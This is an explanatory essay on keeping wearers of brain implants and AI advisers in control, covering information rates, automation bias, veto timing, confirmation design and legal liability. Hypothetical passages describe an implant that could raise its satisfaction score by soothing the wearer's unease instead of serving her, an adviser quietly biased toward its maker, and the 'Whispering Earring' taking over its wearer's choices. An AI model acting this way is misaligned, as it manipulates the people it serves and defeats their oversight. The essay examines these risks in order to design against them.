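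Concentration is a little closer to decision-making. In *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, Basu, Yousefi and colleagues (2021) studied cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response in favour of a better one. Their algorithm monitored for lapses in this ability and triggered current in the internal capsule, a bundle of nerve fibres deep in the brain. Stimulation changed behaviour more when it was timed to the lapses. The current did not supply the answers, so if the method works outside the laboratory, it could leave people more in control of what they do. It is still a proof of concept, and the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes work on memory implants as largely exploratory too.

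### The case for a faster link

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has a more ambitious purpose. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI AS IA*, summarise the reasoning as a warning that continued AI progress will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. In Musk's view, the obstacle is bandwidth, the amount of information a channel can carry each second. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in 2018. "It's just too slow." A faster link to the brain would let people take part in what AI systems do instead of watching from outside. Erler and Müller note that how this would work is much less clear.

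The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued against this route in *Superintelligence* (2014). Implants carry surgical risks, and healthy people can get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, by the estimate Bostrom uses, and the brain has specialised machinery for interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it, which are most of the brain, also became faster. An implant that could do their work would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and Bostrom points out that it could run just as well outside the skull.

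Bostrom's argument is about whether an implant would be useful, but it also applies to who would decide. If the extra thinking happens in the implant because the brain can't keep up, a faster connection does not make that thinking the wearer's own.

Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), doubts that a person would survive merging with AI. Nobody knows whether microchips can support conscious experience. If they can't, people who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would lose it, however intelligently they went on behaving. Even if chips can be conscious, a radical enough change to someone's memory and ways of thinking might produce a different person. Her objections apply most strongly to replacing brain tissue, and less directly to an implant that leaves the brain intact and supplies fast advice. The wearer of such an implant would still exist,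 but the implant could overrule them.

### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument assumes that people form thoughts much faster than they can speak or type them. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that they do not. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. A reader of English can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore produces about ten bits a second.

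Slow fingers do not seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, taking in about 11.8 bits a second while hardly moving. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many activities.

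| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, measured in 17 languages | 39 |

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about ten bits a second through any implant, so he might as well use a telephone. Implants can still be worthwhile for people who cannot speak. T15's average of 56 words a minute is a little under five bits a second by the same arithmetic, so a better device could help him a good deal more before it reached a typist's rate of about ten.

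One critic of the estimate, the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts the rate needed to describe a person's posture at about 465 bits a second (14 × 3.32 × 10). This assumes that the body has 14 main groups of joints, that each can be in any of ten positions, which takes 3.32 bits to specify, and that the positions are recorded ten times a second.

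Paradromics makes high-bandwidth implants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, and its calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely. The same method would overstate the information rate of typing. With 32 equally likely keys, each keystroke would carry five bits, and ten keystrokes a second would give 50 bits a second, five times the figure that allows for the predictability of English. Joint positions are predictable too, since the position of a walking person's left knee can be used to estimate that of the right. The true figure for movement may still be well above ten bits a second, but most of it would describe how the body carries out a choice the person has already made.

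Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, raises a more serious doubt. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang thinks a large increase in speed is unlikely, because people still have to form an intention, recognise it as theirs and authorise it, and more electrodes would not obviously speed up any of these steps. But researchers would have to measure how fast that inner stream runs.

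### Checking one choice in eight

Suppose an implant makes 20 choices a second, each among 16 equally likely options. Picking one option out of 16 takes four bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, so the implant produces 80 bits a second. A wearer who can take in ten bits a second could review at most one choice in eight, and would have no attention left for anything else.

This bound is rough, and its assumptions could be wrong in either direction. At the reading rate of 45 bits a second, the wearer could follow more than half of the choices. Predictable choices would also be easier to follow. If the wearer expected a particular option and the implant chose it 90% of the time, with the other 15 options equally likely the rest of the time, each choice would carry about 0.86 bits instead of four. The implant would then produce about 17 bits a second, and a wearer who can process ten bits a second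 could in principle follow nearly 60% of the choices.

But judging a choice is harder than following it, because the wearer would need to know something about the 15 options the implant rejected and what each would have led to. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The true proportion could therefore be far below one in eight for difficult choices, though nobody has measured it because the implant hasn't been built.

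Spot checks would help the wearer catch recurring faults. If one choice in a hundred were bad and the wearer always recognised a bad one, checking 150 random choices in a minute would give a 78% chance of finding at least one. By then the implant would have made 1,200 choices, about 12 of them bad. That might be acceptable if the choices concerned the wording of routine emails, but finding a bad choice afterwards would help little if it had already emptied the wearer's bank account.

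### Governing by goals

A wearer might govern a fast implant by choosing the goals and leaving the individual choices to software. People do not normally review everything that happens on their behalf. Jiang describes a skilled Rubik's cube solver who decides a few times a second which face to turn or which learned sequence to use, while trained reflexes, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube handle the rest. The head of a hospital sets priorities and budgets without approving each prescription, and people still consider the head to have control over the hospital.

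Leaving the details to a machine works well when the goal is simple. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robot to give them a sip of beer. The person can say what they want in a few words and can tell whether they got it. Paradromics objects that people also want to do things for themselves, and compares the arrangement to playing a basketball game by saying "left" while a robot throws the ball. Missing most of the fun is a real loss, but the player still makes the only decision the game requires, which is where the ball goes.

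Broader goals are harder. Suppose Ines tells a future implant to keep her on good terms with her colleagues, and it supplies her opinions and arguments in meetings. It could easily do this by agreeing with everybody. Ines would rather lose a friend than let an unsafe design through, but she never told the implant because she did not expect friendship and safety to conflict. People often discover what matters more to them only when they have to choose.

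The head of a hospital can rely on staff to understand many things nobody has written down, and to ask when an instruction seems likely to have strange results. Erler and Müller describe proposals for an AI adviser that would monitor a person's mental state and surroundings, and work out what the person's stated values imply. Its advice could be only as good as the person's statement of those values. They also describe Lara and Deckers's alternative, an adviser that questions people so that they think more carefully. This would suit Ines better, because a question about the unsafe design would let her find out what she thought of it. But she would have to answer at the speed of a conversation, and the implant would lose most of its speed advantage.

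Ines also has to be able to judge the results. She can see that her colleagues are friendly, but she can't see the objection she would have raised if she had thought about the design herself. A hospital can be judged on audits, death rates and patients' complaints, some of which come from people other than those being judged. Ines has no such independent source if she knows about her implant's choices only from its summaries. Erler and Müller want advisers to give a detailed justification for every recommendation, but Ines could not read 20 justifications a second. They also warn that a company might design an adviser to favour the company's interests. A slight bias of that kind could go unnoticed for years if the results were otherwise good.

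Even perfect information would not be enough if the implant changed the standard she used to judge it. Suppose it also calmed her whenever she felt uneasy about having given in, as Robert's did with his worries about the job. That unease was how she would have found out that the goal was wrong. If the software learned from how satisfied she was, it could raise its score by serving her better or by making her easier to satisfy, and the score alone wouldn't show which it had done. Staff who flatter or mislead the head of a hospital still can't adjust how much the head cares about patients.

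Requiring an implant to leave its wearer's values unchanged would be too strict, because good advice changes people's minds all the time. If a friend persuades Ines that she worries too much about being liked, she can remember the argument, repeat it to someone else and later decide that it was a bad one. She could do none of this if the implant changed her feelings directly with electrical current. Her control over the implant's goals would be most secure if the implant could affect her values only through reasons she could examine.

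### How readily people defer

A wearer who could check some of the implant's choices might not bother, particularly if it was usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task and a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

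Experts do the same. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of decision aids in medicine and other fields, and found that wrong decisions were about 26% more likely with wrong advice than with no advice.

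People do not defer to every machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. But the wearer of an implant that made 20 choices a second would not notice most of its mistakes, and so could not react to them.

Deferring to the implant can also be sensible. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, an implant is right 95% of the time and its wearer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The implant will be right and the wearer wrong in 19% of cases, and the reverse will be true in 4%. When they disagree, the implant is therefore right about 83% of the time. A wearer who knew these figures and wanted correct answers would accept the implant's answer even after careful thought had led to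 a different one. The wearer's judgement would then make no difference to the result, even though nobody had taken the decision away.

The calculation applies only where there is a correct answer that does not depend on the wearer. It could give Ines a reason to trust the implant about whether a design is unsafe, but not about how much a friendship is worth to her. If one device advised her on both, she could easily come to trust it about friendships because it had earned her trust about designs.

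Relying on a machine may also make people worse judges of it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI was the cause, the doctors had lost some of the skill they would need to notice its mistakes.

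### The whispering earring

Scott Alexander's short story *The Whispering Earring* (2012) imagines an extreme case, a magical earring that advises its wearer, beginning each time with "Better for you if you...". The advice is always better than what the wearer would otherwise have done, though not always the best possible. At first the earring speaks only about important decisions. Later it advises on breakfast and bedtime, and finally it directs individual muscles in a rapid language of hisses and clicks. Its wearers are successful and well loved, but when they die, the parts of their brains used for thinking turn out to have wasted away.

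The story seems to imply that a life of perfect advice leaves nobody to live it. One objection is that this is persuasive mainly because the wearers' brains waste away. Without that detail, the story is about people who take good advice and are glad they did, much like someone who has always had an excellent doctor. But a patient still decides what to do with their health, while the earring eventually makes those decisions for its wearer too.

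Another objection is that, on the extended mind view, the wearer's deliberation might have moved from the brain to the earring. To give advice that suits one person and not another, the earring must contain a very detailed model of what that person cares about. If the model reproduced the way the wearer weighs things up, there would be some reason to call the result the wearer's choice. But all we know from the story is that the advice turns out well for the wearer, and a parent can choose well for a small child without choosing as the child would.

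Another fair objection is that the earring is never wrong, whereas any real implant sometimes would be. A wearer who had stopped thinking would be helpless when the device failed. This makes a real implant more dangerous than the earring, but it doesn't settle whether perfect advice would itself be harmful. People who care only about how their lives go may see nothing wrong with such advice, but those who also want to work things out for themselves would miss part of what they wanted, even if the results were good.

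The earring first tells every new wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer refuses, it never repeats the advice. By the rules of the story this advice is true, so wearing the earring is a mistake, even though each later suggestion is better than what the wearer would have done without it. A wearer with unlimited time to check the suggestions one by one would have approved them all. The control test also stops working by the end, because it depends on what would happen if the wearer wanted something else, and the wearer no longer forms wishes apart from the advice. The decision that mattered was whether to keep the earring on, and wearers had to make it at the start, when they knew least about what it would do to them.

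## How can an implant be built so that its wearer can stop, correct and direct it?

The earring's wearers had one chance to take it off, before they knew what it would do to them. The wearer of a real implant should have more chances than that, but a way to stop the implant is useless if the harm comes before anyone can use it. A veto works only if

delay before an irreversible effect ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

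The delay starts when the device first gives some sign of what it is about to do. If it gives no sign, or the wearer is asleep, no delay is long enough for the wearer to stop the device.

### How long stopping takes

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how quickly people can stop an action. In *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, Michel, Garnier-Allain and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 132 students. An arrow appeared on a screen, and the students pressed the matching key as fast as they could. On a quarter of the trials the arrow soon turned red, which meant they should not press.

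Researchers can't time a successful stop directly, because there is no key press to measure. They estimate it by assuming a race between two independent processes, one leading to the key press and one stopping it. The arrow turned red after 306 milliseconds on average, and stopping took an estimated 231 milliseconds, so the stop process finished at about 537 milliseconds, just before the average key press at 554. The program kept adjusting the delay before the arrow turned red so that people succeeded in stopping about half the time.

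An implant's designer would need to allow more than the average of 231 milliseconds. The students' times varied with a standard deviation of 36 milliseconds, so a delay set at the average would be too short for about half of them. The students were also young and healthy, and they did not have to decide whether to stop, because red always meant stop.

They also only had to hold back their own movement. To stop a device that is already acting, its wearer has to produce a new command, which is more like the key press that took 554 milliseconds. The decoder then needs time to detect that command. Adding the lag of 160 to 240 milliseconds in T15's running text gives a total of 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. This total is only rough, because the figures come from different people doing different tasks. Judging whether a whole sentence is right would take longer.

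### A duel with a computer

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can cancel a movement after a computer has predicted it. A later review by the same group, *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describes the experiment as a duel. Ten people wearing scalp electrodes pressed a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point for pressing while a light was green and lost one for pressing after it turned red.

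At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the readiness potential, the slow build-up of brain activity that Libet had studied. In the next two stages, the program turned the light red when it predicted a press.

People pressed while the light was still green in about one-third of trials, down from about two-thirds. In about 20% of trials they pressed after the light had turned red, and in about 15% they began to move but stopped before reaching the button. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and they did not move. They may have cancelled a movement, or the program may have wrongly predicted one.

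To find out which, the researchers had the program leave the light green after some of its predictions. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the leg muscles became active. But when the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever moved, so they had presumably cancelled. A second brain signal of preparation for movement also appeared in the ambiguous trials, but not when the light had turned red at random. At least some of the ambiguous trials were therefore real cancellations.

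The researchers put the point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active. If the light turned red later than that, people could not avoid starting to move, though they could sometimes stop before pressing the button. *Probing for intentions* reports an estimate of about 130 milliseconds from another method. A figure near 200 makes sense if stopping takes people about as long as it took Michel's students, because a later signal would not leave them enough time to stop.

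The computer in this experiment only changed the colour of a light. If it had pressed the button itself as soon as it predicted a press, people would have lost the chance to change their minds while they could still have stopped their own legs. For this reason, the Berlin group warns against triggering critical actions this way. The point of no return also varies between movements, and it may be impossible to tell whether a given movement has passed it.

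### What a pause costs

Designers could give wearers this chance back by adding a pause before every action, but this would slow them down. Someone who makes one selection a second makes 60 a minute. A half-second pause after each selection would cut this to 40, even though half a second is shorter than the rough estimate above. A pause of three-quarters of a second would cut it to 34.

When the wearer can undo an action, pausing before it usually takes more time than it saves. Suppose each selection takes one second, one in ten is wrong, and undoing a mistake takes another second. Each correct result then takes 1.2 seconds on average. With a half-second pause before every selection, it would take 1.65 seconds, even if the wearer caught every mistake in time. Both figures ignore mistakes made during corrections. But if the device paused only before the one selection in twenty that could not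 be undone, the wearer would still make more than 58 selections a minute, compared with 60 without pauses.

### Waiting for the command to move

A decoder that responds only to the brain's command to move, and not to planning, needs no added pause. The second decoder that Aflalo's team tried worked this way on recorded data. Such a decoder would give the wearer roughly the same chance to reconsider as a person has when moving an arm.

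However, people can sometimes cancel a command to move. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* describes evidence that they can do so even after their muscles have started to respond, as long as the muscle activity stays below a certain level. An observer would see no movement. A paralysed wearer's muscles can't filter out these cancelled commands before they reach the device, so a decoder with a low threshold might carry them out.

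Mirabella (2012), in *Volitional Inhibition and Brain–Machine Interfaces*, complained that engineers had almost completely neglected people's ability to cancel an action. He wanted decoders to detect cancellations as well as commands. This may be possible with electrodes in the motor cortex, their usual location, because the brain's signals to cancel seem to take effect there. However, the first demonstration used highly trained monkeys, and he cautioned that it might not transfer easily to people.

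A robotic arm could let the wearer veto a movement later than a real arm would. If the robotic arm takes half a second to reach a glass, it can still stop when a cancellation arrives on the way. A message can't be cancelled like this once the implant has sent it.

### Asking before serious acts

An implant can also let most actions through and require confirmation when a mistake would matter. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues describe a "first-listen" or "first-read" approach, in which the wearer checks a draft before anyone else receives it, as T15 can already do with his synthetic voice. They also suggest that a wearer might use a fast setting while getting dressed with a carer's help and a more controlled one when discussing consent to a medical procedure.

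Speech that is already under way is much harder to stop. Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, point out that a fast implant may speak one phrase while its wearer is attempting the next. The wearer may then have to add another phrase to correct the first, as other speakers do.

Confirmation can fail if it depends on the same brain signals as the act it checks. Suppose a decoder produces an unintended message one time in 100, and an unintended "yes" just as often. If these errors are independent, an unintended message is sent one time in 10,000. But if the same surge of anger causes both, the confirmation is almost useless. Sankaran and colleagues therefore recommend confirming with a signal that is easy to tell from attempted speech, such as an attempted hand movement, which electrodes placed for speech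 can also detect.

Someone also has to decide in advance which acts count as serious. A list of medical and financial decisions would not have included Leah's message to her brother. Wearers could add people or topics to the list, but they would not think of everything.

### An imagined password

The wearer of a speech implant also needs to control when it decodes speech. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, including T15. The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity across these conditions, though the pattern was weaker when participants imagined saying the word. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined speech better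 than chance.

The researchers then looked for words that nobody had asked participants to imagine. T15 and another participant counted shapes of a particular colour on a screen, and a decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. Two years earlier, Sankaran and colleagues had thought private speech unlikely to show up in motor areas. These results weaken that reassurance, which was one of the main ones about such implants. But when participants thought freely about prompts such as a favourite film quotation, most of the output was gibberish.

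Kunz and colleagues tested two protections. The first was for people who operate the implant by trying to speak. Overall activity in the motor cortex differed between trying to say a word and imagining it, even in a participant on a ventilator who could communicate only by eye movements. The researchers were able to train a decoder of attempted speech to ignore imagined speech with high accuracy.

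That would not help people who want to use imagined speech as their input, which participants preferred because it took less effort. For them, the researchers built a system that stays locked until the wearer imagines a particular keyword. They report that it detected the keyword with high accuracy. The wearer can lock the system again the same way.

A password protects a wearer who wants to spend an evening thinking in private, but it is less useful during a conversation. Leah would have unlocked her implant to talk to her brother, so it would have been decoding when she composed a reply she never meant to send. The wearer would also still need to check the output, because between 26% and 54% of the words in imagined sentences were decoded incorrectly with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

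### Using the brain's own error signals

The brain sometimes registers a mistake before the person notices it, as in the unpublished Synchron work that Scientific American described. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) gives the general idea some support, citing a study that decoded, with high accuracy, mismatches between expectation and result that people had not consciously noticed. But because Synchron's result is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell how often its signal is wrong.

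That matters because most selections are correct. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a wearer makes 1,000 selections and 40 are mistakes. Software flags 90% of the mistakes, which is 36, and also 5% of the 960 correct selections, which is 48. If it automatically undid everything it flagged, 4 mistakes would remain and 48 correct selections would be lost, leaving 52 wrong results instead of 40. If it flagged only 1% of the correct selections, about 14 results would be wrong.

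A less accurate signal could still be useful if the software paused to let the wearer decide what to do, instead of undoing the selection. With a half-second pause after each of the 84 flagged selections, the wearer would make about 58 selections a minute. Undoing also gives the wearer what they wanted only if there is an obvious alternative. With two buttons, the wearer probably wanted the other one, but an error signal after a wrong word does not identify the right word.

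An implant may correct a mistake before the wearer knows about it. If the correction is wrong, the wearer sees a choice fail for no apparent reason and may blame their own concentration, as some of the people Kögel interviewed did. The implant could briefly show each correction, so that the cause is clear, and give the wearer an easy way to reverse it.

### Limits, logs and an off switch

Wearers can also direct the software in advance by limiting how much it helps. Farhadi and colleagues describe systems that adjust their level of assistance on the user's instruction, with the demands of the task, or with an estimate of how tired or attentive the user is. Adjustment on the user's instruction gives the wearer the most direct control. For example, the wearer could keep the software's weight in a blended command below one half.

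To choose a sensible limit, the wearer has to know what the software can do and what it is likely to do next. Farhadi and colleagues warn that people lose trust in systems that often override them without a clear reason. But a low limit gives the wearer less help on days when they are tired and need more, so the limit should be easy to change.

A log of what the software contributed would help wearers discover whether their limits were right. In the example of "no" and "now", it would record that the brain activity favoured "no" but the language model chose "now" instead. A doctor who received a surprising answer could check the log before acting. A log cannot stop anything, though, and few people would read thousands of entries. It would be more useful if it listed reversals like this one first.

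The wearer needs a way to switch the system off when everything else fails. Sankaran and colleagues note that people cannot physically switch off current speech implants, and suggest using a highly reliable signal to turn the decoding or the flow of data on and off. If that signal comes from the brain, a decoder that is misreading other signals might misread it too. A stop signal that works without the BCI, such as an eye movement, a foot movement or a sound, avoids this problem.

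Some wearers cannot make such a movement. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report that many people with late-stage ALS cannot use eye trackers, some because their eye movements have deteriorated. Another person would then have to operate the switch, and would also have the power to silence the wearer. The two would need to agree beforehand on when that person could use it.

Designers also need to consider what the device does after the wearer stops it. A robotic hand holding hot tea should stay closed and keep still, since letting go could burn someone. An adaptive stimulator might return to a steady current that the wearer has tolerated before, because switching off completely could bring the symptoms back.

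### Fast, guarded and slow

In September 2026 Nagarajan proposed a way to combine several of these protections. In a "Slow-Fast" BCI, a supervising program adjusts how much the software may do at each moment, based on how clear the brain signals are, how uncertain the system is, what is at stake, the user's state, and goals that the user or a clinician has set.

| Mode | When to use it | What the software does |
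|---|---|---|
| Fast | Clear intention and low stakes | Completes words, smooths movements or reduces effort |
| Guarded | Moderate uncertainty | Shows its confidence, offers ranked alternatives, restricts the action or asks for a quick confirmation |
| Slow | High uncertainty or serious consequences | Asks for explicit confirmation, does nothing, involves a clinician or returns control to the user |

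Slow assistance can also mean leaving some of the work to the user. A patient relearning to move an arm after a stroke needs to make an effort and experience errors, so a robot that completes every movement may improve performance during the session but slow recovery.

Nagarajan wants studies to publish their policy on assistance along with the decoder's accuracy, so that readers know when the system acts by itself, asks the user, does nothing or hands back control. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a faster result came from better decoding or from more help. Nagarajan also suggests measuring how long corrections take and how burdensome confirmations are, and plotting results against the amount of assistance. Such a plot could show where extra help still improves the task score but no longer improves what the user cares about. The published figures for T15 already provide some of this information,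 because they separate sentences that were right at once from those he corrected.

The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally, and it depends heavily on the supervising program. To tell whether "no" is a trivial answer or a refusal of life support, the program would need the other person's question. It might therefore have to record other people's speech, which would create a new privacy problem. It is also unclear what the program should do when the wearer is tired. Nagarajan lists fatigue among the reasons for more caution, but frequent confirmations would tire the wearer further. Letting the wearer choose between fewer messages and less checking would be better than having the program predict their preference.

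### When there is no time to ask

A wearer cannot be relied on to approve an implant's attempt to stop a seizure that is about to leave them unable to respond. An implanted defibrillator, which detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock, has the same problem. A person whose heart has stopped pumping loses consciousness within seconds. No control panel could give the wearer a veto in these cases, so they have to decide in advance whether the device should act.

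An implant is justified in acting without asking only if there is no time to ask and the wearer's answer is predictable. Nearly everyone who accepts a defibrillator would say yes to a shock that saved their life. It would be much harder to predict whether Robert wanted to stop feeling anxious about his job offer, and there was plenty of time to ask him.

Consent in advance therefore has to be specific. The wearer needs to know what the device will treat as an emergency, what it will then do, and how often it will act by mistake or fail to act. A defibrillator can shock someone who is awake and in no danger, and a person might reasonably accept or refuse that risk. The consent should also limit how far the software may change. Patient X's device learned to deliver a different kind of stimulation from the one she had agreed to.

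A wearer's circumstances can also change. A person dying of cancer may not want a defibrillator to shock them in their last hours, and Alex might not want his implant to intervene on the night before an exam. Advance consent should cover how to suspend the device and who can do it if the wearer no longer can. The wearer should also be able to find out afterwards what the device did, though someone like Maya could choose not to look.

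### Why people supervise good machines badly

Even when there is time for a veto, the wearer has to be paying attention, and research on partly automated cars gives some reason to doubt that they will be. Such a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Wen and colleagues write that drivers engage less in controlling the car as the automation improves, and they mention reports of drivers falling asleep. They also describe a study in which the car successfully reminded people to hold the wheel and look at the road, but people still failed to stop it from crashing into an object. They needed to be thinking about driving as well as watching the road.

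An accurate implant would be similarly dull to supervise. At 40 selections a minute, a device that gets one selection in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake every 25 minutes. If engineers reduced this to one in 100,000, the wearer would go nearly 42 hours of continuous use between mistakes and have perhaps half a second to catch each one.

The improvement would still be worth having. Suppose the wearer caught half of the mistakes made by the first device and none of those made by the second. In 100,000 selections, 50 mistakes would get through with the first and one with the second. Poor supervision becomes a serious problem when designers rely on the wearer to catch the rare mistake that does great harm, such as a payment to the wrong person.

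The wearer of a speech implant has one advantage over a driver, who has to notice dangers outside the car. The wearer knows what they were trying to say, so a wrong word may stand out even if they are not watching for it. This does not help with a stimulator that adjusts its own current, since its wearer had no particular current in mind.

Wen and colleagues recommend designing automation so that drivers keep a sense of agency, partly because drivers who lose it may rely on the car too much. Preserving the sense of agency would be risky as the only safeguard in an implant, because people can feel in control when they are not. Wen and colleagues note that reaching a goal can produce a strong sense of agency even when the movements along the way were not what the person expected. An implant that nearly always reached the goal could therefore leave its wearer feeling in control while paying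 very little attention.

At important moments, asking the wearer to choose between options would probably work better than asking them to confirm one. A wearer can easily press "OK" without reading the message, but one who has to choose between "no" and "now" on a screen has to think about which is right.

### Judging the whole design

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to judge a system as a whole, together with the people who make and use it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they were thinking mainly of weapons and self-driving cars. They drew on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility to propose two conditions:

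- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. A fast device can therefore meet both, even if it leaves no time for a veto.

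Suppose a paralysed man is holding a glass with a robotic hand. When the glass begins to slip, the hand tightens its grip within a tenth of a second. He could not have stopped it, but he wants to keep hold of the glass, so the hand does what he has reason to want. If a friend then takes the glass, the sensors may register the pull as another slip. If the hand tightened again, it would fail the tracking condition, because it would be responding to the movement of the glass and not to his reason for letting go. Its designers could make the hand loosen whenever the decoder detects that he is trying to open it, and limit its force so that the friend can pull the glass free even if the decoder misses his attempt. The hand also meets the tracing condition if he has practised with it and knows how it reacts, and if the engineers who set the limit have tested it and accept responsibility for it.

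Later the hospital writes to ask whether he wants an operation, and he has all afternoon to reply. A chatbot drafts a message saying that he is happy to go ahead, because most such replies begin that way. He is tired and approves it without reading to the end. He had far more time than the veto condition requires, but the message reflected what patients usually say rather than his own reasons. He therefore has less control over the message than over the hand, although the hand acts thousands of times faster. If the company had also replaced the chatbot's model the week before without telling him, he would not have understood what it was likely to write. A better design would let him choose yes or no himself before the chatbot helped with the wording.

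The two conditions are too weak for an implant. Any suitable person can satisfy the tracing condition, so an engineer's understanding would be enough even if the wearer understood nothing. The reasons that the system tracks could also be mostly someone else's. The man with Parkinson's disease who kept falling had an adaptive stimulator that stayed within limits his clinic had set, and his doctors presumably understood how it worked. The stimulator might meet both conditions because of their reasons and knowledge, even though his own wish for more current had no effect. Letting him make small adjustments within the clinic's limits would have given him back some control.

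## Who answers for what an implant does, and what do laws require?

Better controls would prevent some accidents but not all. After an accident, courts have to decide who pays and whether anyone committed a crime. Suppose Tomas, who is paralysed from the neck down, steers a robotic arm with a BCI. A program with a camera closes the arm's hand whenever it nears an object, much as the copilot in the California experiment did. At dinner he steers the arm towards a glass just as Priya, a guest, reaches for the salt. The program misidentifies her hand as something to pick up, and the grip breaks two of her fingers. Tomas says he was trying to pull the arm back.

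Priya could blame the company that made the implant and the arm, the clinician who set them up, the firm that supplied the camera program, or Tomas.

### A crime without a bodily movement

Criminal law normally punishes people only for what they do voluntarily, and lawyers have usually assumed that doing something involves moving. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, defines an act as a bodily movement. It requires a voluntary act, or a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. It does not count reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep as voluntary.

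Tomas moved no part of his body. If action literally means "willed bodily movement", he would have committed no act even if he had crushed Priya's hand on purpose, which can't be right. Rainey and colleagues think the law should generally treat acts through a BCI like any others, and they propose broadening the definition to include them.

Courts would still have to decide which brain signals count as willed. Under the Code, a movement can be voluntary if it results from the person's effort or determination, whether conscious or habitual. By analogy, a practised wearer's command could be voluntary even if the wearer was not yet aware of it when the decoder acted. A false alarm would not be voluntary, because the wearer made no effort to act.

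Prosecutors can also look at what the person did earlier. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court held that a driver who knew he was prone to seizures could face criminal charges after he had a seizure while driving and killed four children. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive. Tomas also chose to have the arm on at a crowded table. If he asked a carer to switch it on, his speech counts as a bodily movement. But someone who cannot speak or move might start the arm through the implant, so the old definition would still fail for the people who depend on implants most.

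### When the wearer knows the machine is unpredictable

Lawyers and philosophers worry about responsibility gaps, in which no person meets the usual conditions for blame because a machine's own behaviour caused the harm. Kiel-Chisholm (2024) cites a 2011 discussion of such gaps in the BCI literature.

In *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2018), Bublitz, Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich applied legal principles, mainly from European civil law, to typical cases. According to a summary by their research project, INTERFACES, they found that existing principles can settle most cases and that the user will usually be responsible, even if a self-taught computer program was controlling the harmful movement. Using a machine that may foreseeably do something unforeseeable is enough for negligence or recklessness.

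So if Tomas knew that the arm sometimes picked up the wrong thing, he could not excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. This standard closes much of the gap, but on its own it would make a careful wearer as negligent as a careless one, because anyone who uses a program that learns can expect the occasional surprise.

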